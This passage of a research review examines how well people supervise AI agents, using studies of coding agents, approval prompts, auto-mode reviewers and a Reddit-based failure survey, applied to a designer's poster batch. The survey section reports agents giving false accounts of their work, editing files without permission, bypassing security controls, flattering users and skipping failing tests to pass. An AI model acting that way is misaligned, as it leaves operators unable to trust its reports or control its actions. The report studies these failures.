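| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after rejecting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements were on correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. So people found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. They were more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one.

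A likely reason is that the researchers, who prepared the list of requirements by hand, based the ticks on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it. The checklist repeated the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form, just as checking prices against the faulty spreadsheet would confirm every wrong one.

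The assumptions list gave participants something to question, and several of them praised it. One said it showed that the agent had chosen the most common breed of dog when others were possible. A designer could ask for a similar list in her brief, such as every value the agent estimated, every picture it chose from several and every default it left unchanged. This would help her catch the guessed opening date, but not a price copied correctly from the wrong place, because the agent made no assumption it could report.

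### Attention on the agent's path

When an agent makes a choice, the operator may never look at the alternatives. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using sixteen websites they had built, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the visitor's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent's work and could pause the video or skip the rest if they disagreed with what it was doing.

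Supervision mostly helped people avoid the trick. On ten of the sixteen websites, supervisors avoided it more often than people who worked alone, and on two they avoided it less often. Everyone avoided it on the other four. When the trick was a pre-ticked box, 80% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 33% of people who worked alone. Part of the gain came from the agent, which was the most cautious one Tang and colleagues had tested and was programmed to ask before sensitive steps. Supervisors were also quick to stop the agent when it did something unexpected.

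Yet people noticed manipulation less often when they supervised the agent, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected or the single tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags but changed their mind after going back to the website and seeing that the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 supervisors had to guess why the agent had done something, which used up attention they could have given to the page.

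The gap between 66% and 59% is small, and the participants watched videos instead of directing a live agent. Even so, the comments describe a problem that designers are likely to face. If the agent picks one photograph of a loaf from a folder of forty and lays out the poster around it, the designer will probably judge whether the poster works, but she may not ask whether a better photograph was available. A contact sheet with three candidates would show her alternatives before the agent commits to one.

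### Images, layouts and video

No published experiment appears to have measured how many faults people find in images, page layouts or videos that an agent has made. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with an image-editing task among its three tasks. In that task, a simulated agent carried out twelve steps, such as removing objects and adjusting colours. The planted fault was a wrong mask (the outline that tells the software which part of a picture to change), which prevented the agent from removing an object.

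The experiment compared a single check at the end of a job with checks during it, at points calculated to minimise the expected time. The 48 participants finished the image job 7.5% faster with the extra checks, saving 17 seconds on a job of nearly four minutes. Across the three tasks they saved 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the fault came early and only 2% when it came in the middle, and they took 4.5% longer when it came late.

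These figures concern the burden of a fault that people find. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how many participants overlooked the wrong mask. Their formula assumes that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly, but in the coding experiment, people who checked usually missed the silent defect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also requires a clear line between correct and incorrect results.

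In their preliminary study, eight people each supervised real agents on five tasks, including an image edit. They missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials, all in hotel booking or a cooking game. An object that should have been removed from a photograph is presumably easy to see, so this result is little evidence that people would notice missing bleed or a low-resolution crop, which leave the picture looking normal on screen.

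Two other studies used visual work but didn't measure how well people find errors. In the experiment behind *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI system draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had errors, and then bid on the chance to use it. The researchers told participants the error rate, so they didn't have to find the errors themselves. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people altered a screen design to match a reference image, some of them using the AI tool Figma Make. The researchers measured time and asked participants to rate the quality of their own work. Given the confidence ratings in the coding experiment, such self-ratings can't replace a count of the remaining faults.

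For now, the coding results are probably the best guide to structural faults in a file, such as live text converted to a picture, because finding these faults, like finding bugs in code, requires someone to open the file and test something specific. The coding results are a poor guide to visible faults such as a clumsy crop, because people can see a whole poster in a second but can't do that with a program.

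### Small samples, frequent faults and low stakes

| Experiment | People | Share of items with a fault | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 4 of 6 functions, 2 of them silent | 28 of 71 silent defects fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three displays | 12 | 6 of 9 answers | About half of the wrong answers |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final interface | 12 | 4 of 8 answers | 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display |
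| Tang and colleagues | 22 | All 16 websites | Avoided in 25% to 100% of cases, depending on the trick |
| Zhou and colleagues | 48 | 6 of 7 runs | Not reported |

The experiments are small. The most worrying result from the final interface is that confidence increased after a missed error, but the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Equal totals can also hide differences in who passes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants tried to correct an agent during replayed runs with fixed errors. By the end, they had passed 18 of 35 scored tests with each of two interfaces, but different people passed with each one.

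Faults were far more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in a designer's working week. Two thirds of the coding agent's functions were faulty, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. A designer whose agent has made good posters for three months has much less reason to check its work. People search harder when they have just learned that something is often wrong, so the experiments probably overstate how many faults a designer would catch.

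Low stakes can make participants check an agent's work less than they would in a real job. One participant in the coding experiment said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more in a serious case. Nobody in the study risked a real loss, such as having to pay to reprint fifty posters. Participants in the Microsoft interface study, however, could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves to see whether the agent was right. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life. A designer who checked a poster this way would have to lay it out again and would save no time.

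Planted faults create another uncertainty. Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that would pass the automatic checks, so the 39% applies only to faults that had already escaped one filter, not to mistakes in general. The result also depends heavily on the type of defect. According to their table, an experiment with only billing defects would have produced a success rate of 75%, and one with only booking defects 8%. Researchers would have to collect the silent defects that creative agents produce in practice before anyone could estimate how likely a designer is to catch them.

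Even a rough figure changes some decisions. In the earlier calculation for approving one sample poster, the operator noticed a shared fault four times in five, and the check was worth doing if a spoiled batch would lose her more than 37.5 minutes. If she noticed only 39% of faults, that threshold would rise to about 77 minutes. She could lower it again by aiming the check better, for example by choosing as her sample the poster for the shop most likely to break the layout and comparing its price with the client's own list.

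### When the idea of "correct" changes

In the browsing studies, participants sometimes changed what they counted as a correct result while they worked, unlike in the coding experiment, where a refund either reduced the total or didn't. One participant asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and said that this was "probably good enough". Others added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once they had the result. Because the aquarium price varied by day, the three people who noticed that it was an estimate proposed different replacements: the average, the highest and the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to adjust their scoring to each participant's latest wishes.

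Changing requirements after seeing results is normal in creative work, and often useful. A client may not know that she wants a darker background until she sees a light one. But the change can affect work that has already been approved. Suppose a designer accepts twenty posters with the loaf cropped close, then decides at the twenty-first that it needs more room. The first twenty no longer meet her requirements, but neither a preflight check nor the agent's list of requirements will show this unless she updates the brief. With an agent she can easily run the whole batch again, which she might not do if she had laid out the posters by hand.

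An operator can also easily lower a standard to fit what the agent has delivered. For example, the agent leaves the pound sign off the price, and the designer decides that the poster looks cleaner without it. She may be right, or she may have talked herself into accepting a mistake that the bakery would have rejected. If she lowered her standard without noticing, she did not choose to accept less, unlike the person who knew a recipe was missing and settled for five out of six.

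The designer can guard against this by listing, before she opens the first file, what nobody may change without asking the client. The price, the date, the logo and the bleed belong on the list, but the crop and the warmth of the light usually don't. If she later wants to drop the pound sign from the price, she has to ask the bakery first.

Researchers who test people on creative files will need a similar division. They can plant wrong prices and missing bleed and count how many people find them. For the crop, they could show an art director the same poster twice, a week apart, and see whether her verdict changes. If it often does, her disagreement with the agent's crop on any one day is weak evidence that either of them made an error.

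## Usage records from people who run agents at work

People in the experiments had little to lose, and they met faults far more often than a working designer would. Companies that sell AI agents have records of people using them in their own jobs for months, where the stakes are real and the mistakes are the agents' own. But nobody has marked which results in those records are wrong, so the records are better evidence of how much people check than of how much they miss. Most of the records also come from programming, where people began using agents early.

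### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. With full auto-approval on, it carries out the job without asking.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions became more common too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

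Growing complacency of the kind Parasuraman and Manzey described may explain the rise in auto-approval. The rise is gradual, as it would be if people relaxed a little after each good result. Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust".

Anthropic prefers another reading, that experienced users have changed how they supervise. A beginner who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In Sheridan's terms, she has moved from approving instructions one by one to monitoring and intervening. A bakery designer who supervised this way would stop approving each text change in her fifty posters, but would halt the run if a town name disappeared.

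The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest form of complacency, in which people start the agent and leave. It doesn't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of the agent's mistakes, because the records don't include the number of mistakes. Suppose a beginner's agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100 and she stops it in 5 of them. An experienced user stops hers in 9 faulty turns. If her agent also went wrong in 10 turns, she caught 90% of the mistakes. If she gave it harder work and it went wrong in 20, she caught 45%, slightly less than the beginner's 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

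Users also often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the user had changed their requirements.

Three other features of the data make the comparison less clear. The product starts new users with approval prompts, so part of the rise in auto-approval is people finding a setting they prefer. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had to run about five a day. The far end of the curve therefore describes very heavy users, who may have differed from typical newcomers from the start. The interruption rate combines sessions with and without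 auto-approval. Experienced users might interrupt often when they are watching closely and hardly ever when the agent runs by itself, in which case both readings would be partly right.

To separate them, someone would have to find the faulty turns in a sample of finished ones and count how many each group had stopped. Moray and Inagaki's objection would still apply, because a user who misses a fault in a trivial script may have been right not to watch it.

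In the same study, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks among Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention is reasonable if the agent improved that much, although Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the simplest tool calls but only 67% of the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but mistakes are probably harder to spot in the complex work, where people were less involved.

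Claude Code does some of the supervising itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic notes that it may not have asked at the right moments.

Most of the supervision in these records was also fairly close. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, up from 25 minutes in the autumn. The records therefore contain little evidence about people who leave an always-on agent to sort footage overnight.

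### Who should answer the approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

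The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most prompts are probably harmless, as Anthropic concedes. If 5 prompts in 1,000 would do damage, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the 1,000. A user who approves 97% refuses 30, which could include all five dangerous prompts or none of them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, a higher rate than for individual steps, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Some of the gap could arise without any difference in attention. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, a plan of sixteen steps has a 39% chance of containing at least one that she objects to. Plans also leave more room for differences in taste. Whatever the cause, users reject far more often when they see the whole job, which is encouraging for Adobe's Plan Mode, though its rejection rate shouldn't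 be expected to match.

Anthropic then claims that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Two of its comparisons concern ordinary approval.

In the first, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding job in an environment built for the study. They knew the researchers were evaluating them but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

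| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Blocked by this reviewer and allowed by the other | 6 | 800 |
| Change over a session | From about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts | None |

This is a large effect, and the decline resembles what happened to people watching steady automation in the 1990s. But the testers weren't protecting their own files and had little reason to care about damage. Each tester also saw only one replaced prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered fifty prompts when they saw it may have clicked quickly from the start.

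The other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged as suspicious. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions only, so if the system had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, such harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

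The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a machine stops obviously dangerous commands more often than a person clicking through prompts on work they don't care about. It includes no comparison with someone who reads each prompt carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports an earlier approval rate of 93%, says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

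Anthropic supplied all these figures about its own product, and it gains when customers let agents run for longer. The figures may still be accurate, but an independent group would need to repeat the tests on people's own projects. Cursor, which sells a rival programming tool, reports that its automated review interrupts only about 7% of chats. That figure is useful to someone tired of prompts, but it doesn't measure what the reviewer let through.

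The change is also reaching people who don't program. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. On the poster job, such a reviewer might well stop an agent from deleting the master artwork. But it would have no reason to block a poster with another shop's price on it, because filling in a price is safe, reversible and expected. The designer avoids three hundred prompts, few of which would have helped her find the wrong price, but she still has to check the files.

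### Directing work one could not do oneself

Whether she can check them depends on what she knows. A second set of records, in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Adobe has a similar division of labour in mind when it calls the user a creative director.

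A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. The rating was based on how precisely she gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she tended to correct Claude or the other way around. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce counted as an expert. Similarly, a designer who can't program but can specify how a script should handle long town names, missing dates and landscape sheets would rate highly on the poster job.

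Success had two definitions. The stricter one, "verified success", required the model to judge that the user had achieved her goal and to find at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or her explicit approval.

| | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
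| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and 5 for novices. These success rates come from comparing similar tasks done in the same month by people in the same broad kind of job. Most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels, and deep mastery added little.

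A user's occupation mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, and people in other jobs in 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Knowing the subject seems to help a lot even when someone's job isn't writing code, which supports Adobe's view of the creative director more than Bainbridge's worry about supervisors who have never run the plant by hand. However, you can't tell from a job title whether someone can program, and plenty of scientists and web designers can.

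The link between expertise and success is probably also somewhat inflated, because both ratings come from the same transcript. If a session goes badly and Claude keeps correcting the user, she looks like a novice partly because the session went badly. If she asks Claude to run tests, the request raises her expertise rating, and the tests also provide the evidence that makes her success "verified". Comparing similar tasks can't remove this bias.

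For an operator, the larger problem is that a session can count as a verified success when tests pass and the user is satisfied. Most of the silent defects that people missed in the coding experiment would have prevented neither, so those sessions could have counted as verified successes here. The laboratory difference between beginners and advanced programmers was in exactly the faults that this measure leaves out. People outside software may get a working result almost as often as programmers do but leave more hidden faults in it. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

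The study is therefore somewhat encouraging for a creative director with no production background, mainly about getting the job finished. A restaurant owner who knows her menu could direct an agent to lay it out and would notice a missing dish. But she would also be satisfied with a page that had no bleed, and her satisfaction would appear in the transcript as success.

### More work than anyone reads

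Judging by the figures for the poster job, an agent can make files many times faster than a designer can check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company where something similar happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for inspection, and merging it adds the changes to the company's code.

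The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, an active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company had reached its target.

| | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
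| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in the early period there were 310 in the later one, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, or nine times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

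People didn't review less in absolute terms. The same percentages imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. The labelled ones also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. This looks more like a shortage of time than misplaced trust in AI, although nearly 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by the end, which left few others for comparison.

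The study therefore strongly supports the claim that the volume of work grows faster than people can check it. It offers less support for the fear that bad work gets through as a result. Reverts, in which someone undoes a merged change, stayed about flat as a share of all pull requests. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than to submit a new feature. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people were looking at less of the code. Similarly, a studio that stopped proofreading its posters could see a steady rate of complaints for months if customers rarely compared the price on the poster with the price at the till. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI, and they don't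 rule out a hidden loss of quality.

Human review declined partly because the company chose, late in the period, to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gain as an upper limit for other firms. When they controlled more strictly for changes that affected everyone at once, the increase they attribute to AI use fell from 2.09 times to about 1.5 times.

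Records from other programming projects are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79% of the merged pull requests written by a person with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five drew more comments. The study suggests that agents' work is merged faster because people give them smaller and better-defined jobs, though lighter checking could also explain it.

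### Where the extra work goes

At the company He and colleagues studied, most work that nobody had time to check went out unchecked instead of waiting. A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found a different pattern later in the process. It combined public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, for more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

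| After adopting all three generations of AI tools | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 30% |

The three generations were tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a bottleneck after the code is written, when people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to publish. In their model, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace human effort at these later stages, is 0.25. A value below 1 means that the two mostly need each other, so doubling the code adds little to final output unless people can also do more reviewing.

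They inferred this bottleneck from the pattern of results and did not time anyone reviewing code. They fitted their model, which they call highly stylised, to the simplest tools, those that complete lines of code. Other causes could produce the same pattern. Developers may start more experiments that they never meant to publish. One release can also contain many more changes than before, so 30% more releases could still bring users far more than 30% more code. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

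It only indirectly supports the claim that agents produce work faster than people can check it, and it weakens the stronger claim that everything an agent makes reaches the public. Something, plausibly human judgement, held back much of the extra work. A designer with 300 agent-made posters would be better off if she used only the 30 she had checked. The rest would do no harm, though she would save much less time than the number of posters suggests.

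About 100,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month were appearing by April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in the app stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them.

### Programming records and creative work

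Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, test it and compare versions before release. Where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, the company expects people to shift more slowly, or in a different way, from approving steps to watching for trouble. Creative work is easy to check in some ways and hard in others. A designer can see a bad crop faster than a programmer can find a bug, but she has no test that fails when the light in a photo of a loaf is too cold, and she can't undo fifty printed posters.

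In the expertise study, arts, design and media was the second-largest occupational group outside software, after business and finance. It was among the groups whose success rate came within seven points of the programmers' in sessions that produced code. But these people were using a programming agent, perhaps to build a website or a script that renames files, so the result is only weak evidence about designers directing work in Photoshop or Premiere, where success might depend on different knowledge.

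A case closer to the bakery job is at Adobe, an Anthropic customer. The team that keeps prices and promotions up to date on Adobe's website, across more than 90 countries and 30 languages, has an agent build and verify the pages in auto mode. Engineers then review the finished changes. The scale is much larger than in the bakery's poster job, but the risk of a plausible price in the wrong place is the same. Anthropic's account includes no count of wrong prices that engineers caught or customers saw.

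Demirer and colleagues cite research on output in creative markets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Goldberg and Lam found a large expansion of supply on a stock image marketplace, which crowded out some established sellers. Both findings are consistent with production growing faster than the attention available for it, but neither study measured how carefully anyone looked at the work before it reached the market.

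Creative software could log more useful evidence. When an agent exports fifty PDFs, the software could record how many someone opened before the files left the folder, how long each stayed open, and how many came back for correction. A studio that kept such a log for a year could see whether its designers stopped opening files before or after corrections became rare.

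## What users and creative professionals report

Usage records show when people stopped an agent or approved its work, but usually not what they thought had gone wrong. To learn that, researchers have to ask users or read what they write to one another. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote on eight Reddit forums about AI between January 2025 and June 2026, and then surveyed 73 experienced users.

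Mittal and colleagues looked for delegation failures, in which an agent does the job differently from how the user expected, even if the job itself succeeds. An agent that makes fifty correct posters but saves one over the designer's master artwork has failed in this sense. The study excluded general complaints, service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent, so a clumsy crop wouldn't count unless the designer had told the agent not to crop.

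### Twenty-three kinds of failure

Mittal and colleagues read posts until they had 15 failures from each forum, and sorted the failures into categories. They then used a language model to search samples of up to a tenth of the posts for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six categories. The final list has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups.

The model then classified every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On 95 posts that two people had also labelled, it was right about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it found only about two thirds of the failures that the people did, so the true totals are probably higher.

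| Group | Kinds | Share of failures | What one user described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on, stopping early or wasting resources | 3 | 29.0% | The agent tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Departing from instructions or from the plan | 4 | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Misreporting | 4 | 17.3% | The agent claimed it couldn't send email, although it had a Gmail connector |
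| Exceeding its authority, or asking too often | 6 | 15.7% | The user wanted advice and the agent rewrote the text |
| Poor social judgement, such as flattery or unearned confidence | 4 | 6.8% | The agent agreed with all feedback |
| Exposing private information | 1 | 2.5% | The agent gave out customers' names and reservation times |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1 | 1.9% | Asked to fix failing tests, the agent set them to be skipped |

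These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. The complaints also come mostly from programmers. Mittal and colleagues looked for forums about using agents for writing, research and office work, but found only ones with fewer than 100 members and little activity. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which studied how software developers discuss supervising agents, warns that goals in creative work may be less precise. A designer who asked for "something warmer" would find it harder to prove that an agent had ignored her.

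Over the eighteen months, the share of complaints about departing from instructions fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about running on and wasting resources grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better and that people give them longer jobs. Some of the rise may be arithmetic, because the shares must add up to 100%.

### Three groups on the poster job

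An agent that keeps running without making progress wastes the bakery designer's time and money, but she will probably notice. The failures in the three groups below are more likely to leave her with wrong files. The poster examples are illustrations, not cases from Reddit.

Most complaints that an agent departed from its instructions are about an explicit instruction it ignored (13.0% of all failures) or a course of action it abandoned partway (11.5%). On the poster job, the designer might approve a plan to crop the master picture for the landscape sheets. The agent might then find that the crop cuts into the loaf and instead extend the background with generated scenery, which the bakery forbids. The designer's review of the plan was sound, but it didn't cover this later change.

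Only 1.8% of the failures were bad plans, while about six times as many were departures from an expected course. Agents may plan better than they follow plans. The low figure could also mean that plan review works, because users who can see and reject a bad plan have little reason to complain about it.

Agents most often exceed their authority by doing work nobody requested (7.5%) or by taking a serious step without asking (4.2%). In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues based on such posts, a user put an agent into planning mode and it began to edit files anyway. The user caught most of the edits through approval prompts. On the poster job, the designer might ask the agent to correct the Leeds price, and it might also replace the logo on all fifty posters with a newer version from the project folder. She would probably check the price and not notice the new logos.

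Misreporting mostly means a false account of what the agent did (10.3%). One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. In a scenario, an agent announced that it had created a document, but the file was empty. The poster agent might report that it exported all fifty PDFs in the printer's colours when it had left the twelve landscape ones in RGB. Misreporting makes other failures harder to find because operators often read the agent's summary first and sometimes read nothing else.

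### What experienced users noticed

The survey ran in July and August 2026 and covered 73 people who used agents about every day. Of these, 45% worked in software engineering, 32% in research and 11% in product design. Each person read descriptions of five kinds of failure, with a short scenario for each, and answered whether that kind had happened to them. They also rated how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar work afterwards. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind.

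Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned flattery, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Neither how often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted nor its share of the Reddit posts had a measurable relation to how many people had experienced it. A studio that asks its designers "has anything gone wrong with the agent?" should therefore expect a short and unrepresentative list. Asking about specific faults, such as wrong colours or replaced logos, would probably uncover more.

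People tended to rate more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness and was among the harder failures to notice, along with acting without permission and misreporting actions. Wrongly denying having a tool scored only 1.83 for seriousness.

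The correlation doesn't prove that hidden failures do more damage. Nearly half of the ratings (178 of 365) came from people imagining a failure they had never experienced, and they may have rated it serious because they pictured it going unnoticed. The correlation is also between category averages, so an individual hidden failure could still be trivial.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They also considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people can only report failures they noticed. Someone who has had the wrong colours in her files for a year without noticing would say it had never happened to her. This would make failures look easier to notice in the experienced group even if experience had taught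 them nothing.

Participants' seriousness ratings were also a poor indication of how much extra work a failure caused. One participant threw away the agent's changes and redid the work by hand, but still rated the failure "slightly serious".

For the longer term, participants most often proposed better instructions (36% of the measures). They proposed restricting permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority, and checking by hand when it had misreported its work. The participant who redid the job now reviews every change before accepting it and no longer relies on the agent's summary. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions than those who had experienced one.

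### Adobe's survey of creators

The largest survey of creative workers on this subject comes from Adobe, which sells them an AI agent. In May 2026, Adobe and the polling firm The Harris Poll surveyed more than 16,000 creators in eight countries, and 85% said that "the final creative decision should always remain with the creator", whether they use generative or agentic AI (Adobe, *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business*, 2026). The figure was 87% in India (Adobe, *96 Percent of Indian Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business*, 2026) and 90% among more than 2,000 Australians (Adobe, *91 Percent of Australian Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business*, 2026).

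The survey defined a creator as someone who publishes digital content several times a month and earns money from it. Adobe describes the respondents as "social-first" creators and distinguishes them from people with full-time jobs in the traditional creative industries. The respondents are therefore more like the YouTube camera reviewer in Adobe's example than a designer who prepares posters for a printer.

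The announcement doesn't give the exact question, but few people would probably say that software should sometimes make the final decision. Agreeing also doesn't commit anyone to checking the work. A designer who scrolls through fifty thumbnails and presses "send" has made the final decision, so the 85% could include people who check every file and people who check none.

Adobe also asked what would make creators most comfortable giving an agent more independence.

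| What would make them most comfortable | Share |
|---|---|
| Being able to review, edit or undo at any point | 44% |
| Seeing what the agent is doing and why | 37% |
| Clear limits on the data and tools it can use | 34% |

These answers resemble the conditions that Passi and Singh drew from their fieldwork, except that Adobe didn't ask creators about their own knowledge. The answers also describe features that Adobe can sell. Two days after publishing the survey, Adobe cited the 85% when it announced its new assistants, as "a principle at the heart of how Adobe is building its creative agent". Adobe's commercial interest may have influenced which questions the company asked and which answers it put in the headline, though that interest doesn't make the number wrong.

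Adobe (2025) also reported a figure of 85% in the survey's first edition, a year earlier, but that was the share of creators who would turn to an AI agent that learns their creative style. It measures interest in an agent and is unrelated to who makes the final decision.

In another 2026 result, more closely related to supervision, 57% of the creators surveyed said that their AI outputs typically need moderate or extensive editing before they can share them. Many creators evidently don't accept the first result. However, the figure includes changes of taste as well as corrections, and it excludes problems that creators left unfixed.

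### What designers and editors keep for themselves

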